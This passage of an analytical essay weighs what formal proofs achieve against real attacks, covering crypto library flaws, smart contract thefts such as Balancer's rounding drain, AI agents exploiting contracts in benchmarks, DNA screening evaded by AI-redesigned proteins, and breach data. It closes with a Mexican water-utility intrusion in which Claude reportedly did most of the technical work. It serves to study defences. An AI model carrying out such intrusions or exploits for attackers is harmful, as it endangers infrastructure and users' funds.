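Cryptographic libraries have many links of this kind. Two people can agree on a secret using X25519, a function that combines each person's private number with the other's public one. A few unusual public numbers always give zero. The function is right to return zero, but the program that calls it is supposed to reject that result. Symbolic Software found that hpke-rs, a Cryspen library that encrypts messages, did not reject it, so an attacker could send such a number and know the secret. The same library numbered its messages with a 32-bit counter that silently returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, which repeats the encryption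 stream, as in the Wi-Fi attack. Better proofs of the underlying ciphers would not have prevented either fault.

Symbolic Software (2026) reported that one client in Cryspen's software for TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, never checked the server's certificate or name. Such a client can agree on a key and encrypt its data correctly but send everything to an impostor. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) criticises Cryspen for advertising libcrux as offering "the highest level of assurance". Bhargavan replied that a library's guarantees extend only to its verified modules, and he announced clearer documentation.

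Timing guarantees can also be lost in compilation. Programmers write cryptographic code to take the same time whatever the secret key is. A compiler may then turn it into code that branches on the key, because the result is the same and the program runs faster. Bhargavan says libcrux relies on careful coding to avoid this and has no proof that the compiled program does. A verified compiler wouldn't necessarily help, because a theorem like CompCert's covers what a program does, not how long it takes.

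Anjana Rajan, who led United States policy on formal methods at the White House, made the general point that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability" in a keynote listed among the seL4 Foundation's 2026 abstracts. One remedy is to prove the links between components correct as well. Fonseca and colleagues tried this with IronFleet by joining the library's specification to that of a simple counter built on it. They then proved that a single request to add to the counter could leave it at any value, which exposed the missing requirement without running any code. The method needs a precise specification on both sides of the link, and hospital systems and control rooms mostly have neither.

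## Financial protocols as a test under real attack

Smart contracts, unlike CompCert or a research prototype, give attackers a strong reason to look for faults, because anyone who finds a serious flaw can often take the contract's money within minutes. The code is on a public blockchain, where anyone can read it. The blockchain also records each theft, so researchers can see when a contract failed and how much it lost. Most contracts can't be changed after deployment. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) adds that many owners use pseudonyms and offer no way to report flaws, so even a well-meaning person who finds one first may have nobody to warn.

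This makes smart contracts a natural experiment in whether software withstands motivated attackers, though an imperfect one. Developers are more likely to pay for proofs when a contract will hold a lot of money, and such contracts also attract the most attackers. A simple comparison of losses with and without proofs would therefore be unfair to the proofs. A single loss in a proved contract is more informative, because anyone can compare what the proof covered with what the attacker did. (On blockchains, "verified" usually means only that the published source code compiles to the deployed program.)

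*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 541 real thefts from 2020 to 2026 by cause. Accounting errors made up 32%, price manipulation 23%, missing access controls 18% and unchecked inputs 17%. Another 9% were reentrancy, where an attacker calls a contract again before it has finished updating its records. None of these is a memory error, so the relevant proofs are about what a contract is supposed to do, and someone has to identify the right property to prove for each contract.

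### What people have proved about Ethereum

Ethereum depends on validators, computers that help decide which transactions to accept. Their owners must lock up ether, the network's currency, as a stake, and every stake enters through a single deposit contract. In 2020, before the contract went live, the company Runtime Verification proved that the contract's bytecode, the instructions the network runs, was correct. *End-to-End Formal Verification of Ethereum 2.0 Deposit Smart Contract* describes the proof's two steps. The team first showed that the contract's shortcut for summarising all deposits gives the same answer as the full calculation. The contract has room for 2³² deposits, and the shortcut updates the summary in about 32 steps instead of billions. The team then showed that the bytecode does what the source code says.

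The work exposed several faults. The contract accepted some malformed deposits that nobody could claim, so their owners would have lost the money. The compiler had also written fixed amounts of gas into the bytecode. Gas is the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation, and a transaction that runs out of it fails. If a later upgrade had raised the gas charged for certain operations, every deposit would have failed, however much gas the sender supplied.

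Runtime Verification admits that it found the gas fault very late. Its specification covered only the current rules, and it noticed the missing requirement only when its engineers went through the specification with the contract's developers. Part of the proof was also done on paper. *Verification of the Incremental Merkle Tree Algorithm with Dafny* (Cassez, 2021) gave the first machine-checkable proof of the shortcut.

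*Formal Verification of the Ethereum 2.0 Beacon Chain* (2021) translates the reference version of the validators' protocol into Dafny and proves, among other things, that it never divides by zero or overflows. The proof doesn't cover the separately written programs that validators run.

Proofs about source code can miss faults that a compiler adds. On 30 July 2023 attackers took tens of millions of dollars from pools run by Curve, a token exchange. The source code specified one lock shared by all the functions that move money, which would have prevented reentrancy. Some versions of the Vyper compiler gave each function its own lock instead, so an attacker could call one function before another had finished. A proof that assumed the compiler was correct would have missed this fault. Work on a formally verified compiler continues, but according to Vyper's *Deep Verification*, no widely deployed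 contract language yet has a complete chain of proof from source to bytecode.

Baek (2026), in *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics*, proves theorems about the deployed bytes of eight contracts, so the proofs don't rely on the compiler. AI agents wrote the proofs in fifteen days, building on existing tools. One contract, WETH9, holds about 2.16 million ether on behalf of its users. Because a contract that refused every request would also keep that ether safe, the theorem also states that a user's withdrawal will succeed if the transaction carries enough gas, and it gives the exact amount used. For one very small withdrawal that empties an account, sending the transaction uses 21,204 gas and running the contract uses 13,940, less a refund of 4,800, for a total of 30,344. Baek compared the formula with 3,748 real withdrawals, and it matched all of them exactly.

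The WETH9 theorem assumes that the contract's records start out consistent, which Baek hasn't checked for the live contract. The starting conditions did hold for another of the eight contracts, which handles validators' withdrawal requests. But one plausible guarantee about that contract, that the official fee had been paid for every request, turned out to be false. Baek concluded, much as DeepMind did after the Signal project, that writing proofs was less of a bottleneck than knowing what the statements mean.

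### The Balancer loss

Balancer is an exchange where users swap tokens with a shared pool. People who supply the pool's tokens receive shares in it. On 3 November 2025 an attacker drained many pools in Balancer's version 2. Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*, counted $128.64 million taken across six networks in under 30 minutes. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the total above $125 million, including copies of Balancer run by others, and reports that about $45 million came back.

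The verification company Certora had checked these pools in 2022. According to its *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), Certora proved that users' shares never add up to more than the pool's official total, and that nobody can create shares without adding assets. Neither property limits what a swap may cost, so they don't fully protect against theft.

When a user asked for an exact amount of a token, the code converted that amount to common units and rounded it down. The pool then charged for slightly less than the user took. The developers wrote in a code comment that they expected the impact "to be minimal", which was right for a pool of normal size. The attacker first made the pools' balances tiny, so the same rounding error became a large share of each swap. Certora concedes that simplifying a pool's arithmetic to make a proof manageable can hide small errors that build up.

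Auditors had come close to finding the flaw. According to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025), the firm reported the same rounding problem in a related type of pool in October 2021, but couldn't tell whether it was exploitable and marked its severity as undetermined. In September 2022, the firm reviewed the type of pool that was later attacked, but the library containing the arithmetic was out of scope.

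### Illustration: one free token at a time

A simpler pool shows how a true theorem can miss such a flaw. Suppose a pool holds 1,999 tokens against 1,000 shares, and a user withdraws tokens by giving up shares. With *T* tokens and *S* shares in the pool, a fair price for *w* tokens is *w* × *S*/*T* shares. One token should therefore cost 1,000/1,999, or about half a share. Shares come in whole numbers, and the program rounds the price down, so the token is free. The next one is too:

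| Withdrawal | Tokens in the pool before it | Fair price in shares | Price charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,999 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 500th | 1,500 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 999th | 1,001 | 0.999 | 0 |
| 1,000th | 1,000 | 1.000 | 1 |

After 999 free withdrawals, the attacker has 999 tokens, almost half the pool, without owning a share. The theft stops there because each share is now worth exactly one token, so rounding no longer matters. If the pool had started with 5,000 tokens, the attacker could have taken 4,000 in the same way.

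Suppose the developers had proved that the price charged is always within one share of the fair price. This is true, and a proof checker would accept it. But the theorem only limits the error in each withdrawal, and an attacker can make as many withdrawals as they like. Over the 999 free withdrawals, the errors add up to about 692 shares. The properties that Certora proved for Balancer would also hold here, since nobody creates a share and the users' shares still add up to 1,000.

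The missing property is that no operation lowers the value of a share. If a withdrawal leaves *T′* tokens and *S′* shares, this means *T′*/*S′* ≥ *T*/*S*, or in whole numbers:

*T′* × *S* ≥ *T* × *S′*

The first free withdrawal violates it, because 1,998 × 1,000 = 1,998,000 is less than 1,999 × 1,000 = 1,999,000. An attempted proof would fail here, as it did for the faulty transfer program.

Rounding the price up fixes the error. The first token then costs one share, and the property holds because 1,998 × 1,000 = 1,998,000 is more than 1,999 × 999 = 1,997,001. In general, if the price *c* is at least *w* × *S*/*T*, then *c* × *T* ≥ *w* × *S*. Subtracting both sides from *T* × *S* gives (*T* − *w*) × *S* ≥ *T* × (*S* − *c*), which is the property. Like the conserved total in the transfer program, the property then holds for any sequence of withdrawals.

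Certora names this property as one of two that would have caught the Balancer flaw. The other is that swapping one token for another and back never leaves a user with more than they started with. Certora proved a version of the second property for Balancer's version 3, using a simplified model of the pool, and says that this doesn't rule out every attack. Baek proved something close to the first property for a contract that the exchange Uniswap has deployed more than 500,000 times. Under an assumption about how the traded tokens behave, the value of a share can fall only through a fee that is part of the contract's design.

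People could have stated and proved the right property in 2022, but they mistakenly chose others. Rounding errors weren't widely seen as dangerous then. Anyone listing properties to prove today would include one about rounding, but may well leave out whatever attackers turn to next.

### Thefts that a correct contract permits

Other large thefts didn't depend on faulty contract code. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* (2026) describes how an attacker stole $292 million from KelpDAO by compromising an outside service and having it sign a forged message. The contract was built to accept that service's signature, so it paid out. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits contracts, lists the theft of $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit through a compromised wallet among the previous year's incidents. That was roughly ten times the Balancer loss.

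Runtime Verification argues that writing a specification helps even here, because it forces people to name everything the system trusts. The company sells this service, but the point is reasonable. A proof about KelpDAO's contract would have had to assume that the outside service was honest. A reviewer might then have asked why the contract relied on only one, though adding a second would still have cost money.

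### AI agents against real contracts

Contracts are also a convenient test for AI attackers because simulated thefts can be measured in dollars. In 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that real attackers had robbed. An agent had an hour to steal funds in a private copy of the blockchain. Ten models together succeeded on 207 contracts, or 51%.

The models might have read about some of these thefts in training. Three of the newer models together succeeded on 19 of the 34 contracts that attackers had robbed after the models' training data ended, with simulated thefts of up to $4.6 million. Two of those contracts accounted for 92% of the money, so the dollar figure doesn't represent the typical contract. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026), using 12 thefts reported after 1 January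 2026. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12, taking a simulated $35 million.

All of these contracts had a flaw that somebody had already exploited, so the success rates don't show how common flaws are. Xiao and colleagues therefore also ran two models on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two exploitable contracts, with exploits worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, slightly less than the exploits were worth. Four days after the models found one of the flaws, a real attacker exploited it.

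The average run cost $1.22, and a developer can pay the same to check a contract before deploying it, which favours defenders who check first. Huang and colleagues' tests suggest that defenders are at a disadvantage after deployment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 identified the flaw in 37.5% of cases. When told the type of flaw and the function containing it, it scored 43.7% on carrying out the theft, measured by the share of the original attacker's profit it obtained. It repaired only 23.4% of the contracts in the repair test without breaking normal use. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked the attack in 98.9% of repairs, but nearly all of those repairs also blocked honest users. Only 94 of the 541 cases were suitable for the repair test, mainly because most of the contracts can't be changed.

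OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 117 flaws from 40 audits. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on exploiting them, against 33.3% for GPT-5 about six months earlier, while models did worse at finding and repairing flaws. OpenZeppelin (2026) examined part of the benchmark and found that at least four of the supposedly serious flaws could not be exploited. It also thinks the models had probably seen many of the audit reports in training. OpenZeppelin has a commercial interest in the quality of audits, but others can check the technical reasons it gives for each of the four.

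These results predate GPT-6 Astra, and none of them separates contracts with proofs from contracts without. A useful next test would be to let a strong model attack only contracts with published proofs, and to record whether each successful theft exploited a missing property, a compiler fault or something the contract trusted.

### Why banks are a different problem

Banks and payment networks also keep ledgers in which a transfer must preserve the total. But much of their software is in COBOL, a language from around 1960, and a proof about a program needs a precise mathematical account of what its language means. As *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* explains, each vendor extended COBOL in its own way, so each version needs its own account. Researchers who attempted one in the 1990s said it covered 40% of the language. Translating the code into a newer language would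 avoid the problem, but proving the translation correct needs the same missing account of COBOL, and replacing old code is slow for other reasons too.

Banks also keep their code and specifications private. This makes flaws harder to find for now, though Xiao and colleagues expect AI agents to get better at working out what a program does without its source. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from pointing out a missing property. Anyone could read what Certora had proved about Balancer, though nobody drew the right conclusion from it in time.

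However, a bank has ways to limit a loss that most contracts lack. If a bank ran the pool in the illustration, staff or monitoring software might notice 999 withdrawals of one token each, and the evening's accounts would show 999 tokens gone with no shares given up. The bank could then freeze the thief's account and reverse the withdrawals, if the money hadn't already left for another bank. The attack on Balancer took less than half an hour. Certora noticed it 30 minutes after it began and identified the cause more than two hours after that.

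Trail of Bits recommends adding similar controls to contracts, including limits on how fast money can leave and a way to pause them. If a pool let out at most 1% of its assets an hour, a 30-minute attack would take about 0.5%. The same limit would delay honest users who wanted to withdraw quickly, and whoever can pause a contract becomes a target for attackers. Such limits are simple to specify and prove, and they reduce losses even from flaws nobody has thought of.

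Human checks and the ability to reverse payments protect a bank mainly against errors in the ledger's arithmetic, which are also the errors a proof is best at preventing. They help less when an attacker uses a real employee's login to make payments that look normal, and a proof about the ledger would not stop those payments either. Proving the ledger correct therefore probably adds less security for a bank than for a smart contract. It would add more as payments become instant, because banks would have less time to reverse them.

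## What can be proved about controls on DNA synthesis

Nobody can reverse an infection, so the main control on engineered diseases has to work before anyone makes them. An AI can design a harmful protein on a computer, but somebody then has to turn the design into DNA. Most laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and some of these companies screen the orders. Tegmark and Omohundro want to go further and have DNA synthesis machines that run only when given a proof of safety.

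Such a proof would have to show both that the machine makes only the DNA sequences its screening rule allows and that the rule allows no dangerous ones. The first claim is about software and hardware, and is easy to state precisely. The second is about biology, and proving that a machine obeys its rule does not prove that the rule blocks every dangerous sequence.

### Whether the machine obeys its rule

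For a machine to make only what its rule allows, four things have to be true:

1. The sequence that the machine submits for screening is the one it then makes.
2. The answer comes from the real screening service and belongs to that order.
3. The machine makes nothing when the answer is no.
4. Nobody has altered the machine.

Conditions 1 to 3 are ordinary software properties, and much simpler than those of an operating-system kernel. Condition 4 is harder because the person who most wants to alter the machine may be its owner, who can open it in private. The HACMS trials excluded physical attacks, so their good results don't apply to this condition.

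Tegmark and Omohundro propose secure hardware that checks every action against a formal rule. If its sensors detected signs of interference, such as changes in temperature, pressure or magnetic field, the device would erase its cryptographic keys and, in some cases, destroy dangerous material inside it. They list a formal model of tamper detection as an unsolved problem, and ideally they want a proof that the device would detect every physically possible attack. They also warn that an attacker could deliberately trigger these protections to disable a machine.

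Condition 2 has had some formal study. SecureDNA, a free screening system that a foundation of the same name launched in late 2022, compares orders with a database of hazards. It scrambles both cryptographically, which hides the order from the database and the list of hazards from the customer. The mathematics of the scrambling already had proofs. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) examined the protocols around it, using a tool that works out every essentially different way a protocol can run when an attacker controls the network but can't break the encryption.

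One of SecureDNA's protocols was meant to let the synthesis company and the screening servers confirm each other's identity. The tool proved that the company could be sure of the server's identity, but it also found runs in which the server was wrong about the company's. An attacker who controlled one server could use this flaw to get around the database's query rate limits, which help keep the list of hazards secret.

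Sherman and colleagues proposed a correction of about five lines and proved that it works in both directions. SecureDNA included it in version 1.1.0. The researchers rated the risk from the original flaw as low, partly because SecureDNA's staff monitor the system for unusual behaviour, using software the researchers had not seen.

The flaw was in the unproved part around a proved core, as with most of the faults in verified compilers and cryptographic libraries. It also resembles a mistake in a 1978 authentication protocol that went unnoticed for 17 years, until a researcher applied a protocol analysis tool. Formally analysing a protocol takes much less work than proving a kernel correct, and a screening system exchanges few enough messages that the analysis can cover them all.

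Sherman and colleagues did not, however, review the biology, the design of the underlying cryptography or the low-level security of the roughly 64,000 lines of code. They also point out that no screening service can stop a malicious owner of a synthesis machine from making whatever they like. The proofs therefore help with condition 2, but conditions 3 and 4 still depend on whoever builds and owns the machine.

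### Three rules for what to allow

Omohundro's rule would let a DNA synthesis machine make only sequences on a list that a biosafety board has approved as safe. He introduced it after Dickson objected that nobody should expect provably safe synthesis machines, because predicting whether a virus will cause disease would require simulating a whole human body at the level of molecules. Omohundro replied that he had never proposed a machine that works out which DNA is safe. The board would decide that, and the proof would only have to show that a rogue AI can't make anything off the list.

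This reply meets the objection by leaving the biological judgements to a committee. The rule would cause a huge number of false alarms, because there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible DNA sequences 50 letters long, and a list of a billion approved sequences would cover about one in 10²¹ of them. Almost all the sequences on such a list would be ones that people had already studied, while much research depends on sequences that nobody has made before. The rule might suit a factory that makes the same few products every day. SecureDNA already has something similar on a small scale, since a biosafety officer can give a customer permission to order particular sequences that the system would otherwise refuse.

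Ammann's rule is a cautious over-estimate of a virus's ability to infect people, in line with her general view that a model can be vague as long as it leaves nothing out. She argues that one can guarantee a virus can't infect a person by comparing each protein it encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and showing that no pair could help the virus get in. This doesn't require predicting how ill the person would become. She accepts that the rule would also refuse some helpful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

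The number of comparisons makes false alarms a serious problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordered gene encodes one harmless protein, that human cells have 3,000 kinds of surface protein, and that each comparison has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the gene passes all 3,000 comparisons with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the rule refuses about 95% of harmless genes. Refusing only 1% of them would require a false alarm rate of about 1 in 300,000 per comparison.

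The rule's gaps matter more. A guarantee requires that the comparisons never miss a real danger, and a computer model that usually predicts binding correctly can't ensure this. Entering human cells is also only one way to do harm. Many bacteria make people ill without entering their cells, and a crop disease could cause a famine without infecting anyone. Ammann is right that a useful bound doesn't need a simulated body, so Dickson's objection is too strong as he states it. But Dickson is right that the step from a molecular property to "this will not hurt anybody" is a scientific judgement that a proof has to assume.

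Existing screening follows a third rule, refusing or investigating orders that resemble known hazards. According to *Beyond sequence similarity*, hazard lists are based mainly on which organism a sequence comes from. Screening software therefore flags harmless genes from regulated organisms and can miss a hazard that doesn't resemble anything listed. The lists are also incomplete. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains that governments don't organize their databases of regulated agents by sequence. In 2025 the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, set up a separate body to compile a list of sequences that every screening system should catch.

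| Rule | Harmless orders it stops | Dangerous orders it could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Approved list | Anything new, until a board reviews it | Whatever the board approves by mistake |
| Over-estimate of cell entry | Some gene therapies and drugs, and more if predictions are imprecise | Harm that doesn't involve entering human cells |
| Similarity to known hazards | Harmless genes from regulated organisms | Hazards unlike any on the list |

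Secrecy makes all of these rules harder to check. The best safeguard against a bad specification is to let many people read it, as anyone can with seL4's. But a detailed list of hazards, or of the sequences a screening tool misses, would help an attacker, so only a few vetted experts can check it for mistakes. SecureDNA's team told Sherman and colleagues that keeping the list secret matters less than they had assumed, since most known hazards are already public. Sherman and colleagues still consider secrecy important, partly because of newly discovered hazards.

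### Screening software and AI-designed proteins

The best evidence on how well the similarity rule works is *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025). A team from Microsoft, DNA companies and makers of screening software tested whether the software would recognise known harmful proteins after AI had redesigned them. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* says that the team produced about 76,000 designs based on 72 proteins, all on computers. heise online's *Study* adds that the team tested four commercial screening systems.

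The systems reliably caught the natural versions. Their performance on the redesigned ones varied widely, and eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that one system flagged only about 23% of them. The software makers updated their products before the team published its results. eWeek gives the average detection rate after the update as 72%, but the study's preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, gives 97%. The figures probably differ because the 97% covers only the designs that computer predictions rated more likely to work like the natural protein. Those designs matter most for safety, but the figure depends on how accurate the predictions are.

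Nobody made any of the 76,000 proteins, so the study doesn't show how many would have been dangerous. Clara Schoeder of the University of Leipzig made this criticism to heise online and added that producing a dangerous protein still takes a lot of expertise. Later laboratory work with harmless proteins is mildly reassuring. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that the design tools tested may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and get past the updated software.

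Their own July 2026 paper tested the updated systems on short pieces of the redesigned genes, because a customer might not order a whole gene at once. Two of the four systems did well without further changes, even on pieces of 50 DNA letters. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous pieces and one flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better.

The researchers scored each system on a scale where 1 means every answer is right and 0 means the system does no better than guessing. On pieces of DNA 50 letters long, the scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8. As a rough guide, in a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless genes, a system that judges 90% of each kind correctly scores 0.8, and one that judges 75% correctly scores 0.5. Customers of a DNA company can't easily tell whether its system is one of the better or worse ones.

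False alarms are a practical problem because real attacks are rare. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year, of which one is malicious, and its software flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff then have to investigate about 1,000 alerts to find one real attack, and after a few hundred false ones they may stop looking closely. Better software and checks on who the customer is would help.

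Updates of this kind resemble patching. Each one catches the designs that the defenders thought to generate, but gives no guarantee about the next design tool. Birte Platow of TU Dresden described the process to heise online as a constant race between attack and defence. Wittmann and colleagues warn that if AI learns to design working proteins that have almost nothing in common with natural ones, the existing software will be useless against them. They think current design tools mostly cannot do this. SecureDNA's developers also expect protein design to weaken screening gradually (*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*).

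The proposed successor is software that predicts what a sequence does instead of what it resembles, but no such system is ready for use. Predicting function may also be impossible for short pieces. The same 50 letters can occur in a dangerous gene and a harmless one, and a rule that looks only at those letters must treat both the same way. No proof or better AI can remove this limit. To tell them apart, the rule would need more information, such as the customer's other orders and the purpose of the work.

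### Who has to screen in 2026

When Sherman and colleagues published their analysis in December 2025, they knew of no law or standard that required anyone to screen orders. The 2024 US federal framework calls for software that recognises hazards in stretches of 200 letters and recommends 50 letters by October 2026. All four systems in the July study had already reached the 50-letter standard for natural hazards, so the question is how many suppliers use such software.

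According to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*, Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the European Union have put forward guidance or legislation on systematic screening. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Homology Trap* (2026), a scenario published in May, projects that an American bill, S.3741, will move through a Senate committee during 2026 and 2027 and lead to compulsory screening. This forecast is weak evidence of the bill's chances. The scenario also warns that such a law might require the similarity checks that AI is making less reliable.

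Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have committed to screening both sequences and customers. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* says that wider adoption remains limited, largely because of cost. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* says that existing checks make it less likely that someone can get a known pathogen's DNA from a participating company without scrutiny. However, a customer can still go to a company that doesn't screen.

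Benchtop machines, which let a laboratory make its own DNA, are a bigger gap. Sherman and colleagues say one costs less than $50,000. SecureDNA's software can run with such machines, but an owner who doesn't want screening has no reason to keep it switched on, and no law requires it. A machine that provably obeys its rule would be most useful here, but the tamper detection it depends on is still an open problem.

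Version 1.1.0 of SecureDNA has an optional feature in which the database returns a signed record of each answer, so a company can later prove that it screened an order. A regulator could then check compliance without reading anyone's orders. Sherman and colleagues had not studied this feature.

### Defences that no proof reaches

If someone does make a dangerous virus, the remaining defences are early detection, air cleaning, protective equipment, vaccines and treatments. Mathematics can help to plan all of these, but we can only find out whether they work by measuring.

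If one traveller in 10,000 carries a new virus and an airport tests 1,000 travellers a day with a test that never fails, the chance of detecting at least one case on a given day is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%. Testing 10,000 a day raises it to about 63%. This arithmetic is provable, but real tests do fail, and nobody knows in advance how many travellers will be infected.

Buterin's estimate of an 18-fold cut in transmission depends on measurement in the same way. If better air only halves transmission, rather than quartering it as he assumes, the total cut is 9-fold, just short of what he thinks would stop measles. This number would be the same even if a verified program ran the ventilation without a software fault.

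Vaccines and treatments can arrive late because they have to fit the disease, or at least its family. AI helps defenders here as well. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* mentions designed proteins that bind to influenza and to the virus that causes Covid-19, and others that could capture a biological agent so that a laboratory can identify it. Ammann imagines linking such work to DNA screening. Researchers would design an antibody in advance for every sequence that could help something enter human cells, and companies would refuse to make a sequence only if no antibody could be found for it. Hospitals could produce the antibodies locally, and widespread monitoring of genetic material would provide the warning. Ammann concedes that this is too hard for current technology.

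These measures count as hardening without restraint. Filters and masks protect people no matter who made the virus, and they work without any agreement about who may build or use AI. But they aren't formally verified, so a society that relied on them would be trusting engineering, medicine and stockpiles.

DNA screening is harder to classify. It isn't restraint in the strict sense, because it doesn't limit AI, but like a treaty it depends on others taking part. One company's screening protects nobody if a rival fills the order, whereas a building's air filters protect its occupants even if the building next door has none. SecureDNA's developers hope that free screening will make governments more willing to regulate, because the rules wouldn't put domestic companies at a disadvantage. They also argue that countries in the Biological Weapons Convention may already have a duty to require screening,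 since Article IV obliges them to prevent the production of biological weapons on their territory.

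## How real intrusions get in

Incident records are the most direct evidence of how many real intrusions formally verified software would have stopped, because they cover targets that attackers chose rather than systems that researchers picked for trials and audits. In two large annual reports from 2026, about a third of intrusions began with a software flaw.

### How the two reports count

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. The cases come from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers targeted attacks that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, investigated during 2025, so the victims are organisations that called in outside experts.

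| How the intrusion began | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Deception by email or similar message | 16% | 6% |
| Deception in a live conversation | 6% | 11% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Supplier | 48%, overlapping with other rows | 5% |
| Earlier break-in by another group | No figure | 10% |
| Malicious or compromised website | No figure | 8% |
| Insider | Counted separately | 6% |

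The two reports agree on software flaws, and much of their disagreement elsewhere comes from definitions. Verizon counts a supplier as involved whenever a flaw in a bought product let the attacker in, so one break-in can appear in two rows. Mandiant's 5% covers only attackers who used a foothold in one organisation to reach another. Verizon's figure for credentials would have been 16% if the company had not started counting live deception separately. Verizon also found that attackers abused credentials at some stage, whether during or after entry, in 39% of breaches.

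Neither report's table has a row for misconfiguration. Verizon counts it as an error, along with documents sent to the wrong person and lost devices, and errors account for about 8% of all breaches. In a typical misconfiguration, somebody puts a data store on the internet without access controls, so strangers can open it without breaking in. Verizon's table excludes errors and insider misuse. Including them lowers the share of breaches that began with a software flaw from 31% to about 27%.

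Both samples are biased. Verizon says its cases may not represent all breaches, because publicly disclosed ones are more likely to reach it. It also expanded its bulk collection of cases from large extortion and espionage campaigns, where a single flaw in a popular product can produce hundreds of victims. That expansion may explain part of the rise in the share of breaches that began with a software flaw, from 20% to 31% in a year. But Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted bug-finding, so the share may be higher now.

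The main problem for infrastructure is that Verizon counts a breach only when data has reached an unauthorized person, so an attack that stopped a water pump without stealing data would not count. Verizon also calls its information on incidents in industrial equipment sparse.

### Which flaws a proof would have removed

Verizon's scanning data cover flaws that attackers are known to exploit. In 89% of organisations, at least one was a memory-safety failure, and in 85% at least one was an access-control failure. The data don't show which flaws let intruders in.

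Mandiant's list of the flaws that intruders used most in 2025 includes two that memory-safe code could also have had. One was in SAP business software, which let strangers upload files without permission. The other was in Oracle business software, which failed to check properly who was making a request. A proof would have ruled out both if the specification had said that only authorised users could upload files or make those requests, which is an obvious property to write down.

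Installing an existing patch would have fixed many flaws without any formal proof. Verizon found that attackers exploited nearly half of the known flaws it studied almost every day, and 80% of those had been public since before 2024. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the known exploited flaws on their systems, and the median time to a full fix was 43 days. Organisations that don't install patches may not install formally verified replacements either.

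Patching cannot substitute for proof when the attack comes before the patch. Mandiant's summary of its *M-Trends 2026* report (Kutscher, 2026) found that exploitation starts, on average, seven days before a patch is released.

Verified software would therefore have kept out at most about the third of intrusions that began with a flaw. It could also help after entry, since isolation limits where an intruder with a stolen password can go, but the yearly figures don't measure this. Attackers would also adapt. If proofs eliminated software flaws but half of the attackers who relied on them got in some other way, breaches would fall by about 14%, not 27%.

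### Four infrastructure cases

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that American agencies attribute to the Chinese state. In 2024 the agencies said it had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. It usually gets in through a flaw in an internet-facing device such as a router or firewall, then uses real administrators' logins. Verified software on those devices could have blocked the usual way in. It would not have exposed the intruder afterwards, because the logins were valid.

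Such devices are a sensible place to start with proofs, because they do a narrower job than an office computer and sit where strangers can reach them. Kutscher reports that spies favour them partly because ordinary security monitoring doesn't run on them. Many are also old. Verizon found 45,000 to 50,000 cellular modems that their makers no longer support, with management pages that anyone on the internet could reach. Mining companies and utilities use such modems to connect remote sites. Verizon suggests separating the modems from the rest of the network until their owners can replace them.

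NotPetya was malicious software that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017. The attackers, whom Western governments linked to Russian military intelligence, broke into the maker of a Ukrainian accounting program and distributed their code as an update. It then spread within networks using stolen credentials and a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched. Verified Windows code could have stopped part of that spread. But a computer that correctly installs its supplier's updates will also install a malicious one when attackers control the supplier. A verified kernel could have confined the accounting program to its own files if somebody had set up the partitions that way.

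In January 2026 an intruder attacked the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, as part of a campaign against Mexican government bodies. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work, with help from OpenAI's GPT models. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes attacks on credentials and movement through the office network. The case therefore belongs in the stolen-credentials category, at least for the stage after entry.

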